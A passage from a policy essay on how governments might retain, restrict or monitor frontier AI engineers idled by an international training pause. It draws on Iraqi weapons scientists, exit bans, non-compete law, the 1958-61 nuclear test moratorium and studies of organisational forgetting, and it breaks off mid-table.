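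Working with the Americans was dangerous too. Kay, who led the weapons search before Duelfer, said in October 2003 that one scientist was killed immediately after speaking to the team and that another had survived being shot six times. Iraq's higher education ministry counted 146 university professors murdered in the two years to September 2005. Most of these professors probably had no connection with weapons. Some attackers wanted ransom, and others may have wanted revenge on the old regime or its supposed collaborators.

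The occupation authorities also removed senior members of Saddam's Baath Party from public jobs, a policy called de-Baathification. This kept weapons specialists out of many of the universities and ministries that might have employed them, and those who found government work got lesser posts.

Many left the country. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had headed the nuclear weapons project, moved to the United Arab Emirates. The Christian Science Monitor's *A $20 million carrot to keep WMD scientists in Iraq* repeated a November 2003 report that the head of the long-range missile programme had fled to Iran. But in October 2004 the Los Angeles Times wrote that American officials had intercepted Iranian job offers to several nuclear and missile scientists and knew of none who had gone to Iran.

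The newspaper reported that, of the roughly 500 scientists American officials considered most important, about 70 were in American programmes and up to eight were in custody. Others had found ordinary work in Iraq or moved to other Arab countries, but many had vanished, including Obeidi's two former deputies. Before the war, Iraqi ministries had known where these people worked, and UN inspectors had a list of about 3,500 names, though Iraqi officials had padded it to confuse the inspectors.

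Losing their jobs made the scientists harder to track, but the war may have mattered more. They were hiding from soldiers and murderers, and the danger kept investigators from visiting them. If an AI company closed during a pause in peacetime, its former engineers would still pay taxes, answer their phones and see old colleagues. The Iraqi case therefore doesn't show how much oversight a government loses through unemployment alone.

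### A redirection scheme for 140 people

The State Department announced a redirection programme in December 2003, eight months after the fall of Baghdad. It was meant to keep scientists from helping "countries of concern" and to use their skills to rebuild Iraq (Boucher, 2003, *Redirection of Iraqi Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Experts*). Two smaller or less developed efforts followed.

| Programme | Money | Known results |
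|---|---|---|
| State Department centre in Baghdad | $2 million to start, up to $20 million more planned | Just over 140 people by March 2009 |
| Energy Department scheme, from February 2004 | – | A survey of Iraq's scientific needs; two pilot projects, on water and public health, due by the end of 2004 |
| Iraqi Nonproliferation Programs Foundation, from June 2004 | $37.5 million from a fund for Iraqi reconstruction | Purpose not fully settled four months later |

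The first director of the Baghdad centre was Peter Smallwood, an American ecologist. Fox News reported in late 2004 that he had enrolled 116 people and paid them less than $1,000 a month while he looked for jobs for them. Smallwood knew that a neighbouring country could offer ten times as much, and said he could only "make it easier for them to say no." It was too dangerous to visit the recruits at home and check what else they were doing. One of them, the director of a former missile factory, wanted to bring back his staff to make household products, but looters had emptied the factory and he needed $8 million for new equipment.

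Officials described the results generously. In October 2004 one told Arms Control Today that the programmes had "identified and engaged" the overwhelming majority of the relevant people (*Did Iraqi Materials, Experts Escape?*, 2004), but that month's newspaper count was 70 out of 500, or 14%. United Press International's *120 Iraqi scientists no more make weapons* (2005) reports that the State Department said in January 2005 that about 120 scientists were now working in other fields, but many of them may have had a stipend and no job.

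A leaked State Department cable, *Transition of the Iraq Scientist Engagement Program (ISEP)* (2009), gives a franker account. The centre's building was supposed to be a place to meet, study and work, but staff had used it mainly to hand out the monthly stipends, which the department planned to end by March 2010. The programme had about 140 members, which was 28% of the 500 core scientists, or 13% to 23% of the 600 to 1,100 people who a senior Iraqi official thought had real weapons expertise. By comparison, the post-Soviet grants had reached tens of thousands of people.

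Nobody measured whether the stipends stopped anyone from selling knowledge. Kay and Scott Ritter, another former inspector, doubted there was much to sell. Iraq's methods were out of date, and Kay thought a buyer would do better with the A.Q. Khan network. Idled AI engineers would have more to offer, because their methods would be the newest in the world when a pause began.

### Who worked for insurgents and Islamic State

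By March 2005 Duelfer's investigators knew of only one scientist from the pre-1991 weapons programmes who had helped terrorists or insurgents. Other Iraqis had tried to make chemical weapons for insurgents in Baghdad, but had no known connection with those programmes. But the investigators had stopped visiting sites in November 2004 because of the violence, so they could easily have missed people.

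Suleiman al-Afari, who made chemical weapons for the jihadist group Islamic State, is a poor example of a weapons scientist who changed sides. *Iraqi Scientist Says He Helped Islamic State Make Chemical Weapons* (Warrick, 2019), which draws on an interview with him, describes him as a geologist at the industry ministry in Mosul. When American forces captured him in 2016, news reports such as The Christian Science Monitor's *What is the ISIS top chemical weapons engineer telling the US?* had called him one of Saddam's chemical and biological weapons experts. Islamic State went through the ministries after it seized Mosul in 2014 and offered him a job making chemical weapons. He knew little about the subject, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iraqi 'Chemical' Scientist Admits to Assisting ISIS*, but he accepted and managed a mustard agent production line for 15 months.

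Al-Afari said the militants "didn't force anyone" and that he had been afraid of losing his government job. He was a prisoner when he said this and might well have understated his enthusiasm, but if he was telling the truth, the group gained a production manager mainly because it controlled his salary. A government with a covert AI programme could put similar pressure on engineers at a state laboratory. But mustard agent is a century-old weapon that a geologist could learn to make, whereas an inexperienced recruit would be much less useful for training a frontier model.

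Islamic State had at least one veteran of Saddam's chemical weapons program. The US military said in January 2015 that an air strike had killed Abu Malik, who had worked at the program's main plant and joined al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2005.

Former makers of conventional weapons may have done more harm. In 2014 Iraq's prime minister, Nouri al-Maliki, said that former employees of the arms commission were making improvised weapons for terrorist groups in Anbar province. He was fighting a revolt there and had a political interest in blaming it on Saddam's men. But roadside bombs and rockets had also grown more sophisticated, which Liimatainen takes as further evidence that skilled arms makers were involved. If so, the United States aimed its scheme at a few hundred elite scientists and overlooked nearly 50,000 people with skills the insurgents could use immediately. A government that paid only the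 core group during a training pause could make a similar mistake, since a covert programme would also need people to run its chips and prepare its data.

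## Can governments stop AI experts from leaving or changing employer?

Saddam Hussein's government forbade its former nuclear staff to leave their jobs or the country. Other governments have milder laws for retaining people with sensitive knowledge, and could extend them to engineers idled by a pause. These laws can delay departures and make some work abroad a crime. They do little against people who have already left, and courts in democracies would probably reject a general ban on leaving.

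### American export rules that apply to people

Under the American "deemed export" rule, a company that shares controlled technology or source code with a foreign employee in the United States, even in conversation, needs the same licence as if it had sent the material to that employee's home country. Permanent residents and refugees are exempt. In 2014 Intevac, a Californian equipment maker, paid $115,000 to settle charges that it had let a Russian employee see controlled technology without a licence.

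The rule gives an employer a reason to keep foreigners away from sensitive work, but it does not stop anyone from resigning and flying home. It also exempts published research and mostly covers technologies on a control list, so a government preparing for a pause would have to add training methods to the list. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Four months later, under a new administration, it announced that it would scrap the January rule.

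The restrictions that the US Commerce Department published on 7 October 2022 apply directly to individuals. They required American citizens and permanent residents, wherever they lived and whoever employed them, to get a licence before helping to develop or make advanced chips at factories in China. Those affected had five days to comply.

Companies reacted within days. The Dutch firm ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers, and American equipment makers withdrew engineers from Yangtze Memory, China's leading maker of flash memory. The *Financial Times* reported that Yangtze Memory had asked Americans in core technical posts to leave. The *Wall Street Journal* counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Most had to choose between their job and their right to live in America. Gerald Yin, the founder of the equipment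 maker AMEC, kept his job, and the company's annual report for 2024 listed him as a Chinese citizen.

These press reports cover particular companies, so they show that the rule changed behaviour but not how many people quit. The rule's effect on chipmaking is harder to judge because the same package also cut off American equipment. Less than a year later, Huawei was selling a phone with an advanced processor made in China, so the loss of American staff evidently did not stop the industry. In 2023 the department exempted Americans working for companies based in the United States or allied countries, so the rule now mainly affects people employed by Chinese firms.

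### China's travel limits

China has restricted its AI staff more than any other major country has. In March 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. By 2026 the government itself required leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad, according to Bloomberg reports summarised in *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026). In September the authorities began telling some executives at AI and chip companies that their spouses and children needed approval too, even for short trips. The measure is not a complete travel ban, and it is unclear how many families it covers. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) mentions speculation that the aim is to stop whole families from fleeing.

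A new Chinese regulation took effect on 15 September. Article 4 lets the commerce ministry and other departments bar a citizen from leaving the country who has broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). The authorities must normally give written reasons and explain how to appeal, but they need not tell the person anything if doing so could affect national security.

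Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, think the article requires an actual violation and that nobody may lose the right to travel just because of their occupation or employer. But they point out that the regulation sets no maximum length for a travel ban, and they advise companies to take particular care when a core team relocates or an employee joins a foreign competitor, since even a spoken explanation could count as a transfer of technology.

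The approvals that Bloomberg describes seem to depend on a person's job, which Song and Guan say is not enough. The approvals may rest on other rules or on informal pressure. China has long limited foreign travel by senior officials and state executives with access to confidential information. A Taiwanese official quoted in Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) said the regulation legalises border controls that previously had no legal basis.

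The founders of Manus faced such controls before the regulation existed. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Its parent company had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until the summer of 2025, when it laid off staff in China and became a Singapore company, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought it that December. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave China, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry said it knew nothing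 about this.

In April China ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus. By October China had lifted the exit ban on Manus's founder, Xiao Hong, and the company had raised more than $500 million, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026). In early December Manus was quietly reorganising in Singapore.

The exit ban probably helped China break up a sale, but it did not bring the company back to China. It also worked only because both founders, who already lived in Singapore, went to Beijing when officials called them. An engineer who expected a ban could refuse to go if she had no close family in China. That may be why the authorities have started to control relatives' travel.

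### Core technologies and former spies

Taiwan and South Korea, which make most of the world's advanced chips, keep lists of protected technologies and punish people who take them abroad. Taiwan amended its National Security Act in 2022 to allow up to twelve years in prison for passing "national core key technologies" to China or another foreign power. People who work on such technologies with government funding also need permission to visit China. In August 2025 prosecutors charged three former employees of the chipmaker TSMC under the act, accusing them of taking secrets about its newest process to benefit a Japanese equipment supplier.

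South Korea requires companies to report exports of national core technologies or get approval for them. Under a 2022 law, a company with a strategic technology can also sign an agreement with a key specialist that bars the specialist from joining a foreign competitor. With the specialist's consent, the company can ask the government for their border-crossing records. This could suit a pause better than an exit ban, because the engineer agrees in advance and can still travel abroad.

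Korean courts enforce non-compete agreements, but slowly. In February 2024, a Seoul court barred a former SK hynix researcher from working for the American memory maker Micron, with a penalty of 10 million won (about $7,500) for each day he disobeyed. His two-year restriction had begun when he left SK hynix in July 2022, so less than five months of it remained.

The United States has stricter rules for former intelligence staff. Since 2022, people who held certain posts have had to wait 30 months before working for most foreign governments. They may never work for the governments of a few countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Congress acted after three former American intelligence and military operatives admitted to helping a company in the United Arab Emirates hack computers and phones. The three agreed in 2021 to pay about $1.7 million to avoid prosecution under the arms export rules.

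A lifelong ban on working for particular governments is close to what a pause would need. But intelligence officers know when they take the job that they will have access to state secrets. Most AI engineers joined private companies without expecting this, so a government that imposed a lifelong restriction on them afterwards would face a much stronger legal challenge. It could instead offer them money or a new job in return for signing up to the restriction.

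### Non-competes and paid notice periods

A non-compete clause stops an employee from joining a competitor for some time after leaving. In Britain a company can also put someone on garden leave, which means giving them full pay but no work during their notice period. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was using non-competes to stop some British staff from joining competitors for six months, or a year for some senior researchers, and paying them in the meantime.

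The law varies widely:

| Place | Does the law enforce non-competes? | Longest period | Must the employer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No, for almost all employees | – | – |
| Britain | Yes, if a court finds the clause reasonable | No fixed limit; more than a year is rare | No |
| China | Yes, for managers, senior technical staff and others with confidential knowledge | Two years | Yes |
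| Taiwan | Yes, if the employee had access to trade secrets | Two years | Yes, at least half the former salary |
| South Korea | Yes, if a court finds the clause reasonable | No fixed limit | Not always, but it helps in court |

California's law matters most because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there. The US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban non-competes nationwide in 2024, but a Texas court blocked the rule and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025, which left the matter to the states. Congress would probably have to override California's ban on non-competes before they could bind most idled engineers. The British government began consulting in November 2025 on whether to limit or ban non-competes.

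The best evidence on the effects of non-competes comes from Michigan, which made them enforceable in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an old law. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Marx, Strumsky and Fleming used patent records to compare inventors there with inventors in states that still did not enforce non-competes. Michigan's inventors became about 8% less likely to change employers relative to inventors in those states, and the effect was larger for those with specialised skills. When Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015, their mobility rose by 11%, according to *Locked In?* (2022) by Balasubramanian and colleagues.

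These effects are modest, since an 8% reduction means that 92 of every 100 moves would still have happened. Patent records also miss people who never patent anything, including many software engineers. Unlike DeepMind, American companies rarely pay staff to wait, and a clause that came with a year's salary might stop more people from moving.

*Screening Spinouts?* (Starr, Balasubramanian and Sakakibara, 2018) found that stricter enforcement of non-competes led to fewer start-ups by people leaving firms in the same industry, although those that did appear tended to be larger and survive longer. Having fewer start-ups would be a drawback during a pause, because small companies working on permitted models or verification could lawfully employ idled engineers. A government could avoid much of this problem by enforcing non-competes only against prohibited work.

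*Regional disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) reported that Michigan's enforcement of non-compete agreements drove inventors to states that didn't enforce them, especially the more productive and better-connected inventors. Moving from Detroit to California is far easier than moving to a country outside the pause, so the effect would be weaker between countries, but the people most likely to leave would still be those a pause most needed to keep.

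A one-year restriction protects DeepMind because its competitors will have found better methods by the time it ends. During a pause, know-how would keep its value for longer, so the same restriction would only postpone the problem by about a year.

### The duty not to assist

Scher and colleagues would restrict the work AI experts do rather than their movements. Their draft agreement requires each member country to stop people from assisting prohibited research, including its citizens abroad. If France joined, a French engineer who led a training run in a non-participating state would be committing a crime under French law, and so would one who advised the same team by video call from Lyon. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next-closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Help from experienced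 advisers could shorten that time.

Their approach resembles the chip rule of 2022, but it is closer to an older American law on nuclear power, which forbids Americans to help produce nuclear material abroad without permission from the Energy Department. Allen Ho, an engineer and naturalised American, recruited experts in the United States to advise a Chinese state nuclear company on reactor parts and fuel. He pleaded guilty to breaking this law and received a two-year sentence in 2017. The experts he recruited were consultants paid for ordinary technical help, much like the part-time advisers a non-participating state might hire.

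An international duty would have to work in many legal systems at once. A member state could prosecute an engineer who came home, seize her property there or refuse to renew her passport. Other members could arrest her when she travelled, if their extradition treaties covered the offence. The draft also mentions visa bans and sanctions to pressure non-participating states. None of this would reach an engineer who was content to stay in such a state, but she would have to give up going home.

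### The right to leave

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the freedom "to leave any country, including his own". A state may restrict this right by law if the restriction is necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or other people's rights. The United States has ratified the covenant, though American courts do not apply it directly. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it.

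A government could argue that preventing superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the argument is hard to dismiss if the government believes the technology could kill everyone. But any restriction on leaving the country must also be proportionate. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, addressed a very similar case in 1999 when it said that a state may not stop someone from leaving merely because they hold state secrets. By that standard, a travel ban on everyone who can train a frontier model would almost certainly be disproportionate. An order against one engineer might be allowed if it were based on evidence that she had agreed to join a prohibited project and if she could appeal it in court.

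In *Soltysyak v. Russia* (2011), a retired officer who had served at the Baikonur space centre challenged a five-year ban on foreign travel. The European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated his right to leave the country, partly because he could have passed on secrets without travelling. An AI engineer can likewise explain a training method over the telephone, so an exit ban is a severe restriction that does little to protect knowledge.

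The duty not to assist does better on both counts. An engineer could emigrate, teach school or work for a hospital abroad, and would break the law only by helping a prohibited project. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the US Supreme Court upheld a similar restriction, a ban on giving training and expert advice to designated terrorist groups, even when the advice was about peaceful ways to settle disputes. The Court stressed that people remained free to speak and write independently of those groups.

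The draft would also stop people from teaching or publishing prohibited research, which would raise First Amendment problems. A federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that the amendment protects computer source code, so a researcher who posted a new training method for anyone to read would have a serious defence. In 1979 the US government got a court order against a magazine article about how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case six months later after a newspaper published similar information. A pause agreement's ban on advising a foreign programme would probably hold up in American courts, but a ban on publishing papers would probably be much harder to defend.

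### Nationality and proof

By the earlier rough estimate, a duty that follows citizens abroad would cover only about 1,000 of the roughly 2,600 idled engineers who might have worked for American companies. The United States could also bind permanent residents, as its chip rule does, but an Indian engineer on a work visa would escape American jurisdiction by leaving the country. India would then be responsible for her, so the duty would work well only if nearly every country that trains AI engineers had joined the pause.

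People can also change nationality, as Yin did. A rich non-participating state could give a passport to anyone it wanted to hire, and many states refuse to extradite their own citizens. China does not recognise dual nationality, and Song and Guan explain that a Chinese citizen who has settled abroad loses Chinese nationality automatically on choosing another. China's duty to control that person would then end too, unless the agreement extended it to former citizens. Negotiators could do this by fixing the list of people covered as of the day the pause began. Even then, a state would find it hard to punish a foreigner living abroad for work that was legal there.

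A state can ignore these distinctions inside its own borders. China stopped Mao Chenyue, a Wells Fargo banker and American citizen, from leaving in the summer of 2025 and let her leave that September, according to Bloomberg's *China Lifts Wells Fargo Banker’s Exit Ban in US Trade Talks* (2025). An engineer of Chinese origin with an American passport might therefore avoid visiting China during a pause, which would make joint inspections harder to staff.

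Theft of AI secrets is also hard to prove, and successful prosecutions tend to rely on copied files. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage after investigators found that he had copied more than a thousand documents about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account. If he had memorised the main ideas instead, prosecutors would have had little to show the jury. Two engineers trained in the same methods may also solve a problem in the same way without either copying anything.

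The duty not to assist partly avoids this, because a prosecutor would have to prove that the engineer worked for a prohibited project but not which ideas she contributed. Salaries, flights and messages can establish that she worked for it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the agreement from If Anyone Builds It, also makes the purpose easier to prove by presuming that anyone who trains a model above the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. But an adviser could say that she believed her client's work was medical, and much restricted research looks medical at first. Members would also need evidence from inside a state that had no reason to cooperate.

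### Would announced limits cause a rush to leave?

A law that will soon stop people from leaving a country gives them a reason to leave before it takes effect. About 200,000 people left East Germany in 1960, or roughly 17,000 a month. In July 1961, as rumours spread that the government would seal the border in Berlin, about 30,000 left. The government began building the Wall in August. A political crisis over the city also frightened people that summer, so the rumours were not the only cause of the increase.

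China's new regulation may have had a similar effect on a smaller scale. The government announced it on 31 July 2026, more than six weeks before it took effect. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) quotes a Beijing resident who felt no panic "until my social media was full of posts warning about Sept. 15". ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that the internet regulator responded by assuring ordinary travellers that they were not the target. There are no figures on how many AI engineers left in those weeks. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) reports Bloomberg's conclusion that the travel limits could have a slower effect, because specialists with global ambitions may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. The regulation gives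 people a reason to leave before they become important enough for it to apply to them.

How many engineers would rush to leave before a pause would depend heavily on how much notice they had. If 3,300 idled engineers left at the rate that leading Chinese AI researchers have moved from the United States to China, about 55 would go abroad in a year. If an announcement multiplied that rate by ten for 120 days, about 180 would leave in that time, more than the 148 researchers and engineers who built DeepSeek-V3. The tenfold increase is only an assumption, and those who left would spread across several countries. Most engineers would also have no reason to hurry unless a foreign employer had chips ready for them to use.

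Governments could act with almost no notice, as Washington did in 2022, but engineers would see a pause coming because it would need months of negotiation between the United States and China and, in most democracies, a vote in parliament. The duty not to assist would cause less of a rush to leave than an exit ban, because it would still bind citizens who left before it took effect. Foreign staff on work visas, however, might be forced to leave, because they could lose their right to stay along with their jobs. Letting them keep their visas would demand very little of a government and would remove one reason to accept the first offer from abroad.

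## Is it safer to keep teams together or let them disperse?

Laws can delay some departures and punish others, but governments would still have to decide what the engineers who stayed should do. If the old teams kept working together, they would lose their skills more slowly, which would make a lawful restart quicker but also a sudden violation. If the teams scattered, a restart or a violation would take longer, but more engineers would be looking for work and available to foreign recruiters. For a pause of several years, the best compromise is probably to keep individual engineers in well-paid lawful jobs without keeping whole training teams together. For a pause of a year or so, keeping the teams together would make more sense.

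### Four policies

A government could pay or press AI companies to keep their training teams and give them permitted work, such as serving existing models, building small ones and studying safety. It could move the engineers to a public or international body that tests models and checks compliance. It could also put them on paid leave, as Google DeepMind already does with some staff who resign, or let them find their own jobs. Nobody has tried any of these policies on AI engineers during a pause, so the table is based on judgement.

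| | Teams stay at companies | Safety or verification body | Paid leave | Free dispersal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know-how decay | Slow, except for skills that only large runs exercise | Slow for individuals; teams change | Steady, but teams could regroup | Fastest |
| Breakout time | Shortest | Short under one government, longer under several | Grows each year | Longest |
| Spread to others | Few leavers, but a whole team might go | Low, though rivals' staff may learn from each other | Moderate; idle people have time to advise | Highest, mostly one by one |
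| Monitoring | Easy to find people, hard to judge their research | Easiest | Easy to find people, hard to know what they do | Hardest |
| Lawful restart | Weeks to months | Months | Months after a short pause | Perhaps a year or more |
| Yearly cost | Up to $5 billion, partly paid by companies | Depends on size | Up to $5 billion | Little beyond monitoring |
| Pressure to end the pause | Strong | Weak | Moderate | Weaker, because scattered |

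The draft agreement's embedded auditors would make retained teams easier to watch. Payroll records would list addresses for people on paid leave, but no auditor would work alongside them.

Finke points out that people with money at stake would try to influence when the limits ended. Developers would work to meet the agreement's conditions for relaxing the limits, whether or not doing so served the purpose of those conditions. Others might fight to keep the agreement going after AI development had become safe. A company with hundreds of underused training staff would probably push to relax the limits. The staff of a verification body might want to prolong the agreement, since their jobs would depend on it.

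Governments would also care about who could restart first. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If American teams dispersed while Chinese teams stayed together, and the Americans then needed a year longer than the Chinese to restart, the United States would lose that lead. Neither government would want to disperse its teams first.

### How fast do organisations forget?

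An influential estimate comes from the economist Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), which analysed Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar airliner. Benkard treated the company's experience as a stock that grows with each aircraft and shrinks with time:

E_t = λE_{t−1} + q_t

Here E_t is the experience at the end of a period, q_t is the number of aircraft built during it, and λ is the share of earlier experience that survives. Benkard estimated that about 61% survived each year. At that rate, a company that built nothing would keep 37% of its experience after two years, 8% after five and less than 1% after ten.

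Ability would fall more slowly than experience. An old rule of thumb in aircraft manufacturing is that each doubling of experience cuts the labour needed per aircraft by a fifth. By that rule, a company that lost 39% of its experience in a year would need about 17% more labour to do the same work, and after five such years it would need slightly more than twice as much.

Three other economists, Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, think the true rate of forgetting is much lower. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) explains that Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed the costs of the MD-80 airliner while working at McDonnell Douglas. Their model included strikes, parts shortages and grounded aircraft, whose owners sometimes demanded parts from unfinished planes. These disruptions explained most of the cost increases that other researchers had attributed to forgetting.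 Their case is weaker for Lockheed's L-1011 than for the MD-80 because they had to use a substitute for Lockheed's missing data on parts shortages.

They also found that costs rose only slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal. But supervisors and managers had kept working on the production line during the strikes. The strikes therefore resemble a short pause in which a company keeps its team leaders, and they provide little evidence of what happens when everyone leaves.

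Benkard had no records of individual workers, so he could not distinguish between skills lost because workers left and skills that faded among those who stayed. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, could do so for a very different kind of work. They followed individual paramedics through records of every ambulance run for injured patients in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005. Staff turnover contributed twice as much to forgetting as the decay of individual skills.

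If the same ratio held for AI teams, paid leave would avoid about two thirds of the loss from dispersal, because the people would still be available. That estimate is probably too favourable to paid leave, since the paramedics kept treating patients, while engineers on leave might not train a model for years. David and Brachet suggest refreshers and shorter periods of inactivity to slow skill decay, and small permitted training runs could do the same. Dispersal might also do less harm than the ratio implies, because a company that restarted could rehire some of its old staff instead of training novices.

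An AI team would probably forget how to repeat a past training run more slowly than Lockheed forgot how to build aircraft, because the team would still have its code and the logs of old runs.

### Weapons laboratories without tests, 1958–61

The United States once tried to preserve a large technical workforce through a halt of unknown length. President Eisenhower suspended nuclear tests from 31 October 1958, at first for a year, and told the weapons laboratories to continue development as urgently as before. The head of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the laboratories, told them to stay ready to resume testing quickly in case the Soviet Union did not meet Eisenhower's conditions.

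*An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985) is the fullest history of what followed. William Ogle led the test division at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. The government commissioned the book for people who might one day have to resume testing, and Ogle had worked for years to preserve that ability. Both gave him reason to emphasize what the country lost.

Los Alamos put its test division in charge of testing nuclear rocket engines, which gave the division's engineers work close to their old jobs. The radiochemists, who judge an explosion from its debris, analysed samples left over from earlier tests and collected new ones from the rocket engines. Other specialists did worse. The group that measured how fast a nuclear reaction grew split in two, and for some time the laboratory was in serious danger of losing that skill. Another group had made detailed measurements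 inside hydrogen bombs, but the theorists of the time could not use those measurements in their calculations. That group got little support, and its morale was very poor by the end.

Permitted AI work would probably have similarly uneven effects, and preserve the skills of infrastructure engineers better than those of pretraining researchers.

The Defense Department made much less effort to keep its people. In late 1959 the defense secretary ordered all preparations for tests to stop at the new year, and the Air Force Special Weapons Center had 14 people left by 1961. Ogle thought the biggest single loss was probably a group of about 60 military staff based at Los Alamos, which disappeared in the summer of 1959. Before each series of Pacific tests, the group had asked every experimenter what they needed, combined the answers into one plan, and arranged transport and facilities. AI companies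 also have coordinators, who decide which team gets which chips and when. A government that paid only the 150 best-known researchers to stay would lose these coordinators.

The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and carried out 45 tests in 65 days. The United States tested underground in Nevada two weeks after the first of these, but did not test in the Pacific again until April 1962. The laboratories had worked in 1959 towards being able to test in Nevada at 90 days' notice. At Eniwetok, the Pacific test site, the Army group that ran the base had shrunk from 1,000 people to 20 in a year. This contrast supports keeping staff, but other factors may explain part of the Pacific delay, since atmospheric tests faced stronger political opposition than underground ones and the Americans needed British permission to use Christmas Island.

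Time's *The Atom* reports that some specialists left weapons work during the moratorium. One was Frank Shelton, technical director of the Pentagon's nuclear weapons project. He recounts in *Reflections of a Nuclear Weaponeer* that he resigned to study weapons effects at an aircraft company in Colorado and returned to government projects when the Soviet tests began. An expert who has left can therefore come back quickly, at least if the new job is close to the old one.

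The two laboratories viewed the moratorium differently, although both had kept most of their staff. Ogle writes that people at Livermore, in California, were "fighting desperately" for any way to test again. Livermore's director, Edward Teller, was convinced the Soviet Union would cheat. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, thought a halt might benefit the whole world. A new weapon took four years to get from test to stockpile, so he asked, "What do a few months matter?" Retaining a team gives it a reason to oppose a pause, but how hard it fights may depend on its leaders.

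Livermore's main substitute for weapons tests was Plowshare, a plan to dig harbours and extract oil with nuclear explosives. Soviet officials correctly objected that outsiders would struggle to tell such an explosion from a weapons test. Ogle recalls that American experts knew this but thought it improper to say so. No Plowshare explosion took place during the moratorium. An AI company that kept its training team busy with large medical models would face the same objection, that outsiders would struggle to tell this work from banned training, and might have the same trouble answering it.

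Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was secretly preparing its own tests. Both countries had kept enough people to resume testing, so each had reason to suspect the other. But Ogle's account does not show that the American laboratories' work caused the Soviet decision to test.

### What longer bans did to experience

A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere but allowed them underground. The United States committed to staying ready to resume atmospheric tests. Yet in 1985, after 22 years of underground testing, John Foster, a former director of Livermore, judged that this closely related work sustained only a small fraction of the ability needed.

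The United States also stopped underground tests in September 1992. Its laboratories kept their designers employed on stockpile stewardship, a programme that checks ageing weapons with supercomputers, lasers and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. New designers could learn much from this work and from older colleagues, but they could not see their own designs tested. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes an astrophysicist named Guzik who arrived as a doctoral student in 1987, trained under experienced testers and joined the staff in 1989, part of the last generation to work on nuclear tests. Someone who joined at 25 that year would be 62 in 2026.

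Other countries noticed that the nuclear weapons laboratories had stayed open. India refused to sign the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear explosions, arguing among other things that the treaty let the nuclear powers keep improving their weapons without tests. American officials have accused Russia of secretly carrying out very small tests, which Russia denies. A pause that left the leading AI companies' teams in place could draw similar complaints, particularly from states that had never had such teams.

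### One leaver or a whole team

Suppose each of 150 people in the core group has a 1% chance of joining a prohibited project during a pause, and they decide independently. The chance that all of them stay is 0.99^150, or 22%, so the chance that at least one leaves is 78%. But the chance that ten or more leave is about 3 in a million. A state that needed ten experienced people to train a frontier model would almost certainly fail to get them.

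The second figure depends heavily on the assumption that each person decides independently, and people who work together do not. They hear about the same offers, share the same grievances and may refuse to go anywhere without each other. A respected leader who accepts a job can bring colleagues along, as happened when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. Recruiters who need a whole team will also try to hire colleagues together.

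Suppose the same 150 people work in fifteen teams of ten, and each team either stays or leaves as a whole. If each team has a 1% chance of leaving, each person's risk is still 1%.

| Assumption | Average number who leave | At least one leaves | Ten or more leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions, 1% each | 1.5 | 78% | 0.0003% |
| Fifteen teams of ten, 1% per team | 1.5 | 14% | 14% |
| Independent decisions, 3% each | 4.5 | 99% | 1.5% |

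A prohibited project is much less likely to recruit anyone if teams stay together than if they disperse, but more than 40,000 times as likely to recruit ten people. Even if dispersal tripled each person's risk of joining, the chance of the project recruiting ten would be 1.5%, about a ninth of the chance if teams stay together. This is a serious argument for breaking teams up.

Real cases would fall between these extremes. Some people in a retained team would leave individually, and former colleagues in different cities could still contact each other. Ten people from ten separate teams would need time to learn to work together, and some might share a speciality. None of the percentages comes from data on AI engineers, so the table can show how much group hiring matters but not how likely it is.

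### What it would cost to pay them

Keeping teams together would be cheaper than it sounds. The $1 million salary in the table below is an assumption, but it is less than OpenAI's average share award per employee in 2025.

| People paid | Number | Yearly cost at $1 million each |
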